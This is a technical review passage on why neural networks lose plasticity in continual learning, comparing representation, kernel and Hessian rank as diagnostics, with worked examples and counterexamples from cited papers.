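In reinforcement learning, the off-diagonal entries of the kernel have a practical meaning. A training step on one batch also changes the network's outputs for inputs outside that batch, a side effect called churn. To first order, the change for an input x is

−η Σⱼ G(x, xⱼ) rⱼ,

where the sum runs over the examples in the batch. If the kernel has low rank, the gradients for different inputs are strongly correlated, and a step on a few inputs can change the outputs for many others.

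In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) link kernel rank to plasticity. They argue that as an agent moves from task to task, the rank of its kernel gradually decreases, churn grows and learning becomes unstable. To reduce churn, their method, C-CHAIN, penalizes changes to the outputs for a second batch of reference inputs. In 24 continual reinforcement learning environments, including simulated robots and simple video games, it improved performance and beat related methods in most cases.

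*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) explains why less churn should preserve rank. Reducing churn pushes the kernel's off-diagonal entries towards zero. If they all reached zero and every diagonal entry were positive, the kernel would have full rank.

However, C-CHAIN's success doesn't prove that rank is the cause. According to Tang and colleagues' analysis, the penalty both reduces the correlation between gradients and adjusts the size of the training steps, and either effect could improve performance. The penalty may also harm generalisation, because a network relies on the off-diagonal entries to apply what it learns from one input to another. Removing them all would produce the kernel of Xiao and colleagues' chaotic regime.

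Low churn does not prove plasticity either. A network whose hidden and output gradients are all zero has no churn and cannot learn. Prakash and colleagues similarly argue that learning fails once the fast directions have disappeared, even if the outputs are stable.

Three papers from 2026 use kernel rank to explain plasticity loss in reinforcement learning. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* classifies existing remedies by how they protect kernel rank: resets restore it, penalties on the weights or on churn keep it from collapsing, and larger or growing networks provide more of it. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* attributes plasticity loss to churn and kernel collapse, and proposes a new kind of layer as a remedy. *SPHERE* extends kernel theory to policies that combine several specialised subnetworks. All three assume a link between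 kernel rank and plasticity, so their use of the link is not further evidence for it.

Like representation rank, kernel rank depends on what the agent observes. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tracked the kernel's effective rank for several training methods. In a navigation task with rooms of alternating size, the rank changed with room size for every method, because a random walk in the larger room produces fewer distinct views. For a simulated running robot, the rank depended mostly on the task, because adding large constants to the robot's observations saturated the network's tanh neurons.

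### A constant kernel and a declining network

The most direct test of the theory uses a network for which the error formula is exact. Prakash and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden neurons on Permuted MNIST, but they fixed the output weights and also fixed, for each input, which neurons were active. Only the first layer's weights could change, so the network was linear in its parameters. For two inputs x and x′, its kernel with a single output is

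G(x, x′) = (x · x′) × (1/M) Σₕ vₕ² gₕ(x) gₕ(x′),

where M is the number of hidden neurons, vₕ is the fixed output weight of neuron h, and gₕ(x) is 1 if that neuron is active on x and 0 otherwise.

None of these quantities changes during training. A new task rearranges the pixels of all images in the same way, so the inner product x · x′ stays the same. The pattern of active neurons can change, because each neuron's fixed initial weights now multiply different pixels. However, Prakash and colleagues prove that the expected kernel, averaged over random initial weights, is the same for every permutation.

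The network nevertheless lost accuracy from task to task, while the epsilon-rank of its kernel stayed roughly flat, as the theory predicts. The epsilon-rank of a kernel weighted by the curvature of the cross-entropy loss did follow accuracy. This weighted kernel has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Gauss-Newton matrix and, unlike the ordinary kernel, reflects how the network's current predictions affect that curvature.

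This is a strong counterexample to using kernel rank on its own, since the theory should have worked best in this network. It shows that classification networks can lose plasticity without any loss of kernel rank. The kernel may still be informative in ordinary networks, whose active neurons and output weights change during training.

### Changing kernels and several outputs

The kernel of a finite-width network changes during training, whereas the theory of infinitely wide networks assumes that it stays constant. The kernel at a checkpoint therefore reliably describes only the next few steps. Nikolaou and colleagues observed growth in the kernel's trace, which would tend to speed up learning. A forecast for 1,000 steps based on the initial kernel can be wrong in either direction, because some slow directions may become fast during training and some fast ones slow.

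The error formula also assumes that every step uses the whole dataset and the squared-error loss. With cross-entropy, a gradient step still changes the outputs by approximately −ηGr, but r contains predicted probabilities minus labels, which don't shrink by a constant factor at each step. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient separately, so the eigenvalues of G alone no longer determine the speed of learning.

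The Jacobian has one row for each pair of an input and an output, so with n inputs and O outputs, the kernel is an nO × nO matrix. For 64 images and ten classes, it is 640 × 640 and takes up less than 2 megabytes at four bytes per entry. For 10,000 images, it is 100,000 × 100,000 and takes up 40 gigabytes. The computation needed to find all its eigenvalues grows with the cube of nO, so ten times as many inputs require about 1,000 times as much computation.

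Adding up the outputs before computing the gradients would reduce the kernel to n rows and columns, but this is a poor shortcut for a classifier. Softmax, the function usually used to turn outputs into probabilities, gives the same result if all the outputs rise by the same amount, so the sum can change without affecting the predictions or the loss. The predictions can also change while the sum stays fixed, if one output rises and another falls by the same amount. A kernel for the sum can therefore have a high rank even if the network can no longer change its predictions. Using a single output avoids this particular problem, but it leaves out the network's ability to change the outputs for the other classes.

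## Hessian rank

Hessian rank counts the directions in parameter space along which the loss curves. Moving the parameters a short distance along an eigenvector of the Hessian changes the slope of the loss in that direction by the eigenvalue times the distance. If the eigenvalue is zero, the slope stays the same. Lewandowski and colleagues call directions with non-negligible eigenvalues "directions of curvature" and attribute loss of plasticity to a fall in their number at the start of each new task.

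They reason that a network with fewer directions of curvature has fewer directions in which to explore its parameter space. For example, if H stays constant during training, one gradient step changes the gradient from g to g − ηHg, the next step adds a multiple of H²g, and so on. Every update is therefore a combination of g and vectors in the range of H. If H has rank 50, training can move the parameters in at most 51 independent directions, even in a network with millions of parameters.

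However, the loss can still have a slope in a direction without curvature. For example, L(θ) = 3θ has no curvature anywhere, but every gradient step with learning rate η reduces it by 9η. A low Hessian rank therefore limits the variety of the updates but not how much each one lowers the loss.

The Hessian also depends on the data, so it changes with the task, even before the parameters do. Lewandowski and colleagues measure its rank just after the task changes. They prefer rank to sharpness (the largest eigenvalue) because sharpness describes only the most curved direction.

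### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the residual term

The loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs. Differentiating it twice with the chain rule splits the Hessian into two terms:

H = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀCᵢJᵢ + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₒ rᵢₒ ∇²fₒ(xᵢ).

Jᵢ is the Jacobian of the outputs for input xᵢ. Cᵢ contains the second derivatives of that example's loss with respect to the outputs, and rᵢₒ is the first derivative with respect to output o. For squared error, rᵢₒ is the prediction minus the label. The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The second term, called the residual term, contains the curvature of the outputs, ∇²fₒ, multiplied by the errors rᵢₒ.

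A network with two weights, u and v, shows the difference. Its input is always 1, its output is uv, and its loss is ½(uv − y)² for a label y. At u = v = 1 the output is 1 and the Jacobian is (1, 1), so the Gauss-Newton matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 0. If the label is 1, the error is zero and the Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. If the label is 0, the residual term changes the Hessian's eigenvalues to 3 and −1. Relabelling a single example has raised the rank from 1 to 2 without any change in the weights. (An epsilon-rank that counts only eigenvalues above a positive threshold would miss the −1.)

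In this example, and for the two most common losses, the labels affect only the residual term. For squared error, C is the identity matrix. For cross-entropy with softmax, it is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. Neither contains the labels, so a Hessian rank computed from the Gauss-Newton matrix is as independent of the labels as kernel rank is.

Prakash and colleagues use Weyl's inequality to bound the difference between the eigenvalues of the Hessian and those of the Gauss-Newton matrix. When both sets are sorted from largest to smallest, each pair differs by at most the largest absolute eigenvalue of the residual term. If that bound is 0.5, a Gauss-Newton eigenvalue of 2 guarantees that the matching Hessian eigenvalue is at least 1.5, but if the Gauss-Newton eigenvalue is 0.1, the Hessian eigenvalue could be zero.

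They use this bound to justify an L2 penalty. A penalty of q‖θ‖² adds 2q to every eigenvalue of the penalised loss, so a large enough q keeps all the positive Gauss-Newton eigenvalues positive. But this extra curvature only pulls the weights towards zero and does not help the network fit the labels. Baveja and colleagues found that networks with an L2 penalty can fail to learn despite a high rank. Lewandowski and colleagues avoid part of the problem by always measuring the Hessian of the loss without the penalty. In the supervised experiments of Prakash and colleagues, q was at most 0.001, which adds at most 0.002 to each eigenvalue, too little to lift a zero eigenvalue above their threshold of 0.03.

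### The same eigenvalues as the weighted kernel

The Gauss-Newton matrix and the neural tangent kernel are both products of the Jacobian with its transpose. Let J be the Jacobian for all inputs together and C the matrix with the blocks Cᵢ along its diagonal, and define A = C^(1/2)J. Then, leaving out the factor 1/n,

AᵀA = JᵀCJ (the Gauss-Newton matrix),

AAᵀ = C^(1/2) JJᵀ C^(1/2) (the loss-weighted kernel).

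Suppose u is an eigenvector of AAᵀ with a nonzero eigenvalue λ. Multiplying AAᵀu = λu by Aᵀ gives AᵀA(Aᵀu) = λ(Aᵀu), so Aᵀu is an eigenvector of the Gauss-Newton matrix AᵀA with the same eigenvalue. The argument works in the other direction too, so the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, even though AᵀA has a row for each parameter and AAᵀ has a row for each input-output pair.

For squared error, C is the identity, so the weighted kernel is the ordinary kernel. Kernel rank and Gauss-Newton rank are then equal if both are computed with the same inputs and rank formula, and any threshold is adjusted for the factor 1/n. A study that reports both has therefore not tested two independent diagnostics.

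In classification, the two ranks can differ because C depends on the network's confidence. With two classes and a single output, C is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.999. A network that becomes very confident can therefore lose almost all its Gauss-Newton curvature while its Jacobian stays the same.

This probably explains what Prakash and colleagues observed in their linearised network, where the weighted kernel lost rank but the ordinary kernel did not. The change must have come from C, so the fall in curvature would reflect overconfident predictions rather than a reduced ability to change the outputs. Overconfidence can still slow learning, because the network has to undo large outputs before it can fit the new labels.

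### From activations to curvature

A layer's part of the Gauss-Newton matrix also depends on its input activations, and this is where representation rank enters. Let a be the vector of activations entering the layer and δ a gradient passed back to the layer's weighted sums. The corresponding gradient of the weights is the product δaᵀ. The layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix is an average of terms

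(aaᵀ) ⊗ (δδᵀ),

where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or KFAC, replaces the average of these products with the product of the averages:

average(aaᵀ) ⊗ average(δδᵀ).

The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of the two ranks. The first factor's exact rank equals that of the matrix of activations entering the layer. If that rank is 300 and the gradient factor has rank 10, the approximate block has rank 3,000. If the activation rank falls to 30, the block's rank falls to 300. Prakash and colleagues derive their effective-rank penalty from this relationship.

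For the output layer with squared error, the KFAC approximation is exact, and the block's rank is the representation rank times the number of outputs. For other layers, KFAC can overstate the rank. Suppose a and δ are both (1, 0) in one example and both (0, 1) in another. The true block is the average of two rank-1 matrices and has rank 2, but each KFAC factor has rank 2, so their Kronecker product has rank 4. Raising the activation rank therefore raises the rank of the approximation but not necessarily that of the true matrix.

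The approximation is accurate if activations and gradients are statistically independent. Prakash and colleagues note that this holds in deep linear networks with squared error. KFAC also ignores curvature between weights in different layers, so it doesn't show whether the layers' directions of curvature are redundant.

### Four estimators

Computing the exact Hessian is feasible only for small networks. The Permuted MNIST network of Prakash and colleagues, with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, has about 2.8 million parameters. Its Hessian has nearly 8 trillion entries and would need about 31 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Keeping only the diagonal would save memory but can't be used to measure rank, because a diagonal matrix has full rank unless some of its entries are zero, however redundant the original directions were.

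The Lanczos method avoids storing the Hessian H because it needs only products of H with vectors, which a program can compute without constructing H. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by H, and uses the results to build a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the distribution of H's eigenvalues. Prakash and colleagues use this method on 2,000 examples and smooth the result with narrow bell curves. The share of the distribution above 0.03 is the epsilon-rank divided by the number of parameters.

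The Lanczos method estimates extreme eigenvalues well but has difficulty separating the many small ones from zero. Lewandowski and colleagues rejected it because those small eigenvalues can determine the rank. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, similarly warn that iterative methods of estimating rank are useful only for spectra with clear gaps, which network Hessians lack. Lanczos is therefore better suited to counting eigenvalues that exceed a threshold well above zero than to finding the exact rank.

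Another option is to compute only the Gauss-Newton matrix, JᵀCJ, and leave out the residual term. Lewandowski and colleagues considered this inefficient because C seemed to prevent them from replacing the large matrix with a small one. Defining A = C¹ᐟ²J solves this problem, because the Gauss-Newton matrix is then AᵀA, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as AAᵀ. For 128 inputs and ten outputs, AAᵀ has only 1,280 rows and columns. The related Fisher matrix averages outer products of loss gradients, with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. For softmax cross-entropy, it equals the Gauss-Newton matrix on average, but drawing a single label per input makes it noisy.

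The empirical Fisher uses the true labels instead. It is SSᵀ, where the columns of S are the per-example loss gradients g₁, …, gₙ, and it has the same rank as the smaller matrix SᵀS. Lewandowski and colleagues chose it because it needs only one gradient per example.

### What the empirical Fisher measures

For squared error with one output, the gradient for example i is rᵢ∇f(xᵢ). The entries of SᵀS are therefore

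gᵢ · gⱼ = rᵢ G(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ,

where G is the neural tangent kernel. Each row and column of the kernel is multiplied by the error on the corresponding example. If the network fits all the labels perfectly, every error is zero and so is the whole matrix. The Hessian does not vanish at a perfect fit unless the Jacobian does, because only its residual term disappears.

The two-weight network at u = v = 1 shows how much the estimators can differ. The table gives the two eigenvalues of each matrix.

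| Label | Error | Exact Hessian | Gauss-Newton | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 3, −1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 4, −2 | 2, 0 | 8, 0 |

Unequal errors can distort the empirical Fisher's rank even if none of them is zero. Suppose the kernel on ten inputs is the identity matrix, so all ten directions are equally strong. If the error is 1 on one input and 0.01 on the other nine, the empirical Fisher has one eigenvalue of 1 and nine of 0.0001. Its plain energy rank is 1, while the kernel and the Gauss-Newton matrix both have a plain energy rank of 10.

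With cross-entropy, the empirical Fisher can also be far too large. If a two-class network assigns the correct label a probability of 0.001, the squared derivative of the loss with respect to the output is about 0.998, but the curvature is about 0.001. Such confidently wrong predictions are common after a sudden change of labels, and they contribute about 1,000 times as much to the empirical Fisher as to the Gauss-Newton matrix.

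Lewandowski and colleagues justify the estimator by arguing that a direction of zero curvature is orthogonal to all the per-example gradients, so the empirical Fisher is also zero in that direction. The linear loss L(θ) = 3θ is a counterexample, since its curvature is zero but its gradient is 3 and its empirical Fisher is 9. Similar cases can arise in practice, because cross-entropy is nearly linear in the outputs when a network is confidently wrong.

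The argument does work with the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. For squared error, zero Gauss-Newton curvature in a direction v means Jᵢv is zero for every example. Moving along v then changes no output to first order, so every per-example gradient is orthogonal to v. With softmax, v could also raise all the logits for an input equally, but that doesn't change the loss. The exact rank of the empirical Fisher therefore never exceeds that of the Gauss-Newton matrix on the same examples, and it can be much lower, as at a perfect fit.

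Kunstner, Hennig and Balles (2019) argued against using the empirical Fisher in place of the Hessian to rescale optimisation steps, because the Fisher is not guaranteed to capture the Hessian's curvature. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but reply that they need only the relative decline in rank, and that other researchers have found inner products between per-example gradients informative about learning.

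They also compared the estimators with the exact Hessian. To make this possible, they reduced MNIST images to 36 numbers with a random projection and used networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, which have about 3,600 parameters. They divided each rank by its maximum and compared the results at the start of each task. The empirical Fisher was accurate during the first few tasks, when plasticity was declining. It remained accurate for ReLU networks, but became less accurate for leaky ReLU networks after the decline, though it still followed the general trend.

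This check is good evidence that the empirical Fisher can track a decline within a single run of a small network. Measuring at the start of a task also avoids the worst case, since random new labels make most errors large. But the check does not show that the estimator would put two networks in the right order when one is much more confident or already fits part of the new task.

### The rank of a healthy Hessian

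A low Hessian rank is normal even before training. Singh and colleagues studied deep linear networks, whose neurons simply pass on their weighted sums, with random initial weights and no biases. They proved an upper bound on the Hessian's exact rank and found a formula that matched the computed rank in their experiments. If the inputs vary in every dimension, it is

rank = P − Σₗ (Mₗ − q)(Mₗ₊₁ − q).

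Here P is the number of parameters, M₀, M₁, … are the layer widths from input to output, and q is the smallest width. A linear network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and ten outputs has 2,794,000 weights and q = 10. Its Hessian rank is 67,540, or 2.4% of the maximum.

The share falls as networks widen, because the number of parameters grows with the products of neighbouring widths, while the rank grows only with the sum of the widths. If the hidden layers have 2,000 neurons each, the rank rises to 127,540 but the share drops to 1.3%. A low share therefore does not indicate damage, and shares from networks of different widths are not comparable.

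Nonlinear networks have a higher exact rank, but much of the excess comes from tiny eigenvalues. Singh and colleagues computed the full Hessian of a small ReLU network and kept only as many of its top eigenvectors as the formula for linear networks predicts. These reproduced the Hessian with an error of 0.002%.

Some flat directions are unavoidable in ReLU networks. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 1.01 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1.01 does not change the network's outputs. If the network fits its data perfectly, the loss is flat in that direction, so there is at least one flat direction for each active neuron. These directions don't prevent learning, because moving along them doesn't change the predictions.

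Hessian rank can also fall because training succeeds. In the linear network with hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the Gauss-Newton matrix has a rank of 7,840, and the residual term supplies most of the rest of the Hessian's rank. If the network fit its task perfectly, the residual term would vanish and the Hessian rank would drop by 88%. New labels would bring back both the errors and the residual term. Singh and colleagues observed the residual term's rank falling in a small ReLU network as its errors shrank.

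The Hessian rank is therefore best compared with that of a fresh network of the same architecture on the same new data, or with the rank on earlier tasks of equal difficulty. Even then, a low rank at the start of a task is ambiguous, because the network may have lost directions it needs or may already fit the task so well that the residual term is small.

### Evidence from four streams

Lewandowski and colleagues tested their claim on Permuted MNIST, random-label MNIST, random-label CIFAR-10 and Continual ImageNet. In general, when networks with nonlinear neurons lost plasticity, the estimated Hessian rank at the start of each task declined too. Leaky ReLU networks kept their plasticity for longer, but did not regain lost directions of curvature.

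When Lewandowski and colleagues trained the tanh networks from their small MNIST experiment on more tasks, the error eventually rose and the Hessian rank fell, while representation rank remained constant. This is stronger evidence for Hessian rank as a metric than a fall in rank alongside rising error in a network that deteriorates from the beginning, because here only the Hessian rank changed as the error rose.

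Lewandowski and colleagues used the same diagnostic to explain why leaky ReLU networks made larger updates even as they lost plasticity. They measured the cosine of the angle between g and Hg, keeping only the largest singular values of H. The cosine was lower for leaky ReLU than for ReLU, which they interpret as updates spreading into directions outside the Hessian's main subspace. But the cosine can be low even if the gradient lies entirely inside that subspace, so the result is weak evidence for their explanation. For example, if g has equal components along eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1 and 100, the cosine is only about 0.71.

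They then trained networks with penalties that keep the weights similar to their initial values. Regenerative regularisation compares each weight with its own starting value. Their new Wasserstein penalty sorts the weights in each layer and compares them with the sorted initial weights, so swapping two weights within a layer doesn't change the penalty. Both penalties preserved plasticity and Hessian rank, and the Wasserstein penalty gave the lowest error on CIFAR-10 and Continual ImageNet. Representation rank often fell in these networks even though they kept learning. However, the penalties also limit the growth of the weights, so these results do not prove that curvature explains the preserved plasticity.

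Larger networks showed the same pattern, although greater width or depth delayed the loss of plasticity. Lewandowski and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10 images with new random labels every 20 passes through the data. Its error fell over the first few tasks and then rose as the Hessian rank declined. With a penalty, the error settled slightly above the lowest error the unpenalised network reached. Lewandowski and colleagues say it is unclear why networks lose directions of curvature during training.

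All these comparisons use the empirical Fisher, which is closely related to the Gauss-Newton matrix and the kernel but is not the Hessian. They therefore show a drop in the diversity of the per-example loss gradients. The study measured Hessian rank directly only for the small networks on projected MNIST.

### Spectral collapse on Continual ImageNet

Prakash and colleagues provide more direct evidence because their Lanczos estimates use the full Hessian. On Continual ImageNet, a convolutional network trained without any remedy had a wide range of positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50. By task 300, all but a few eigenvalues were close to zero, which they call spectral collapse. When they penalized both large weights and low effective rank, the spectrum stayed wide.

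They also plotted final test accuracy on each task against the Hessian's epsilon-rank at the start of that task, averaging over five runs. The fitted line sloped upwards, so tasks that began with more directions of curvature tended to end with higher accuracy. But accuracy and rank both tend to fall as the number of tasks grows, so the task number might predict accuracy about as well as rank does.

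Networks trained with continual backpropagation, which resets little-used neurons, kept both their plasticity and a wide spectrum of Hessian eigenvalues. On Permuted MNIST, networks trained with an L2 penalty lost only about 1% of their accuracy, and their eigenvalues covered a narrower range than those of networks that lost none.

However, the grouping of methods by outcome is not entirely consistent. For the Continual ImageNet spectra, Prakash and colleagues list L2 among the methods that preserve plasticity, but L2 fails on that stream in their overall results. They may have drawn the spectra from a better-than-average run. Comparing rank with outcome for each run would be more convincing.

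The relationship is much weaker on the CIFAR-100 stream with a growing number of classes. Prakash and colleagues found no clear link over all 20 tasks between Hessian rank and how well the network did compared with a fresh one, although the link was clearer for the first ten tasks, which are more alike in difficulty. They conclude that the epsilon-rank does not accurately measure spectral collapse on this stream. By the last task, the network has already trained on 95 of the 100 classes, so the Hessian at the start of the task is nearly the same as at the end of the previous one. Its low rank may only mean that the network has already learned most of the data.

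This failure matters in practice because real tasks often overlap with earlier ones. Hessian rank worked best on streams where all tasks were equally hard and each required a new mapping from images to labels.

### Collapse in the weight matrices

In *SingularClip*, Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) use "spectral collapse" for a different change, in which the singular values of a network's weight matrices become very unequal. They measured each weight matrix's condition number, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. In a convolutional network on random-label CIFAR-10, this ratio grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the last.

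They did not measure the Hessian's spectrum, but the singular values of the weights plausibly affect it. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each weight matrix W. If W has a singular value of 0.001 in some direction, the part of the gradient in that direction reaches the earlier layers at a thousandth of its size. The gradient factor in the KFAC approximation then shrinks in that direction, and the Gauss-Newton matrix would tend to lose curvature.

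Kastner and colleagues tested how the singular values of weight matrices affect learning by changing them in untrained networks. They set d singular values of each matrix to 1 and the others to about 0.00001, then rescaled the matrices to keep their overall size the same. The smaller d was, the more steps the networks needed to fit a subset of MNIST perfectly. Because the networks had no training history and differed in a controlled way, this is better causal evidence than a correlation during continual training. But the experiment manipulated weight matrices, and without Hessian measurements one can't tell how much of the effect came from curvature.

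Kastner and colleagues' remedy, SingularClip, periodically moves all the singular values of each weight matrix into a range such as 0.5 to 2. It outperformed six other methods on five supervised streams. Limiting only the largest singular values helped less, and raising only the smallest ones gave results similar to no treatment. They attribute the last result to continued weight growth, which slows learning in networks with normalisation even if the singular values remain well balanced.

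## Why high rank does not guarantee learning

A network can have high representation and kernel ranks and still be unable to reduce its loss at all. Wang and colleagues prove this with two counterexamples, one for regression and one for classification, each using a network simple enough to check by hand.

### A network with zero output weights

The network has one hidden layer of M ReLU neurons, a single output and no biases. It computes

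f(x) = vᵀ ReLU(Wx),

where W contains the hidden weights and v the output weights. There are n inputs, with n no larger than M. Input i has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, so the weighted sum of neuron j on input i is the single weight Wⱼᵢ. One can therefore choose the activation of every neuron on every input separately.

Let qᵢ be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output, which for half the squared error is the prediction minus the label. If the loss is the average over the n examples, the gradients are

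∂L/∂v = (1/n) Φᵀq,

∂L/∂wⱼ = (1/n) vⱼ Σ qᵢxᵢ,

where Φ is the representation matrix, wⱼ contains the incoming weights of neuron j, and the sum runs over the inputs on which that neuron is active.

In both counterexamples, all the output weights are zero. The gradient with respect to the hidden weights contains the output weight vⱼ as a factor, so it is zero, and only the output weights can change in the first step. Their gradient is also zero if Φᵀq = 0, which means the errors are orthogonal to the activations of every neuron. The whole gradient is then zero, so full-batch gradient descent never changes the weights, whatever the learning rate.

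A network with zero output weights can still learn if Φᵀq is not zero, because the first step changes v and the hidden weights receive a gradient from the second step on. While the output weights are zero, the neural tangent kernel reduces to ΦΦᵀ.

### Regression: errors where no neuron is active

In the regression counterexample, each of the first n − 2 inputs activates one neuron of its own, with an activation of ½. The last two inputs activate no neurons. The labels are 0 for the first n − 2 inputs, and 1 and −1 for the last two.

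For n = 4, neuron 1 can have the weights (½, −1, −1, −1) and neuron 2 the weights (−1, ½, −1, −1), while all the weights of the other neurons are −1. The network then outputs zero on every input. Zero is the correct output for inputs 1 and 2, so these examples give no gradient. The network is wrong on inputs 3 and 4, but every neuron is inactive there, so they give no gradient either. Because each example's gradient is zero, mini-batch descent is stuck too. Full-batch descent would stay stuck even with trainable biases, because the errors on inputs 3 and 4 cancel in the gradient of the output bias.

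The loss never changes from its initial value, even though the representation matrix has n − 2 equal singular values and the kernel has n − 2 equal eigenvalues. With n = 100, the effective rank of both is exactly 98. The energy rank is also 98, whether one sums the values or their squares, because 97 of the 98 equal values make up only 98.98% of the total.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues take a network that also has zero output weights, and therefore the same initial loss, but has random hidden weights. Each activation is √(2/n) or zero with equal probability. After one step, the outputs for all the inputs are

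(η/n) ΦΦᵀy,

where y contains the labels. The expected value of ΦΦᵀ/n is λ(I + J), where λ = M/(2n²) and J is a matrix of ones. The labels sum to zero, so Jy = 0, and the expected outputs are ηλy. With a learning rate of η = 1/λ, they equal the labels.

The actual outputs deviate from this average, but less so in wider networks. Wang and colleagues prove that one step removes at least a fraction 1 − 1/A of the loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

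M ≥ C n² A ln(2n/δ),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the other quantities. To remove 99% of the loss with 99% probability when n = 100, the condition requires about 10 million times C neurons. The average outcome is much better than this bound suggests. Adding up the variances of the outputs gives an expected remaining loss of (2n − 1)/M times the initial loss, so 20,000 neurons are enough to remove 99% on average.

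### Classification: neurons that respond equally to both classes

The classification counterexample has no inactive inputs. The inputs are split evenly between two classes, and the network uses the logistic loss. When the network outputs zero, it gives each class a probability of ½, so the error is −½ for every input in one class and ½ for every input in the other. The table shows the activations for n = 4.

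| Input | Label sign | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues use activations half as large, which doesn't affect the argument. Multiplying neuron 1's column by the label signs and summing gives 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The other three columns also give zero, so Φᵀq = 0 and the gradient vanishes. For larger n, the activations across classes are 2/n. Each neuron has n/2 of them, which sum to 1 and cancel the 1 on the diagonal.

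Every neuron has the same average activation for both classes, so raising any neuron's output weight would help one class exactly as much as it would hurt the other. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes the approximate version of this problem, in which the average representations of two classes nearly coincide and the gradient of the output layer is therefore small.

With n = 100, the effective rank of the representations is 98.6, and the energy ranks of the representations and the kernel are both 98. In a wide enough random network, one step again removes almost all of the loss with high probability.

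Wang and colleagues prove only that full-batch gradient descent is stuck here. The gradients of individual examples are nonzero and cancel only when averaged over all examples, so a mini-batch with more examples from one class will usually change the output weights. This first step cannot reduce the loss over all examples, because zero output weights are already the best choice for these activations. But once the output weights are nonzero, the hidden weights can change too, and the network may begin to learn.

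The stuck checkpoint in the classification example is a saddle point, where a suitable small change to both layers reduces the loss. The stuck checkpoint in the regression example is a local minimum, because the last two inputs still activate no neuron after any sufficiently small change.

### Which diagnostics fail

The theorems cover only representation rank and kernel rank, but we can also calculate the active-neuron fraction and Hessian rank for the regression example. The table compares the stuck checkpoint with a typical random network for n = 100 and M = 20,000.

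| Quantity | Stuck checkpoint | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss removed by one step | 0% | 99% on average |
| Effective rank of representations | 98 | about 88 |
| Squared energy rank of representations | 98 | 98 |
| Effective rank of kernel | 98 | about 19 |
| Squared energy rank of kernel | 98 | 1 |
| Active-neuron fraction | 0.5% | 100% |
| Exact rank of Hessian | 98 | about 30,000 |

Both effective ranks and the kernel's energy rank are higher for the network that cannot learn. The Hessian's exact rank, however, clearly separates the two networks.

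When v = 0, only two parts of the Hessian can be nonzero. The first is the curvature in the output weights, ΦᵀΦ/n, which has rank n − 2 at the stuck checkpoint. The second consists of the mixed second derivatives for vⱼ and Wⱼᵢ, which equal qᵢ/n if neuron j is active on input i and zero otherwise. These are all zero at the stuck checkpoint because the only inputs with errors activate no neuron. The Hessian rank is therefore n − 2, or 98.

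In the random network, about three quarters of the neurons are active on at least one of the two inputs with nonzero labels. Each of these neurons adds one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so together they add 1.5M to the rank. The remaining neurons add n − 2, for a total rank of about 30,100.

This success depends on the rank formula. As the random network gets wider, a single eigenvalue dominates its Hessian and the squared energy rank falls to 1, while it remains 98 at the stuck checkpoint. More generally, according to *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt, 2025), a network can lose trainability despite a high Hessian rank if the learning rate is often too large for the gradient noise or for the variability of the curvature.

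The active-neuron fraction at the stuck checkpoint is (n − 2)/M. This is 98% if the network has only 100 neurons, but it is close to zero in the wide networks needed for the comparison with random weights, where it would correctly indicate a problem. A small change to the example removes this warning. Assigning 200 of 19,600 neurons to each of the first 98 inputs makes every neuron active and keeps the representation and kernel ranks at 98, but the last two inputs still activate no neurons.

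### Whether the examples are contrived

An ordinary training run is unlikely to produce exactly these checkpoints, because their output weights are all zero and no two inputs share a nonzero component. Real images have nonzero pixels in common, so learning from one image changes the weighted sums for others and can revive neurons that were inactive on them.

The labels in the regression example are also unusual, because all of the error lies in the 2 dimensions out of 100 that the representation does not cover. If the label vector pointed in a random direction, the probability that even half of its squared length lay in those dimensions would be about 2 in 10¹⁵. For random labels, a rank this close to the number of inputs nearly guarantees that the output layer can fit most of the label vector's squared length.

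Natural labels tend to be even more favourable. In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu (2026) measured how CIFAR-10 labels are distributed over the kernel's eigenvectors. Apart from the few largest eigenvalues, the squared component of the labels along an eigenvector was roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue. The squared component of the error was roughly proportional to the eigenvalue itself. Both patterns persisted throughout training, so very little of the error lay in the slowest directions. Marreddy and Liu attribute this to similar inputs usually having similar labels.

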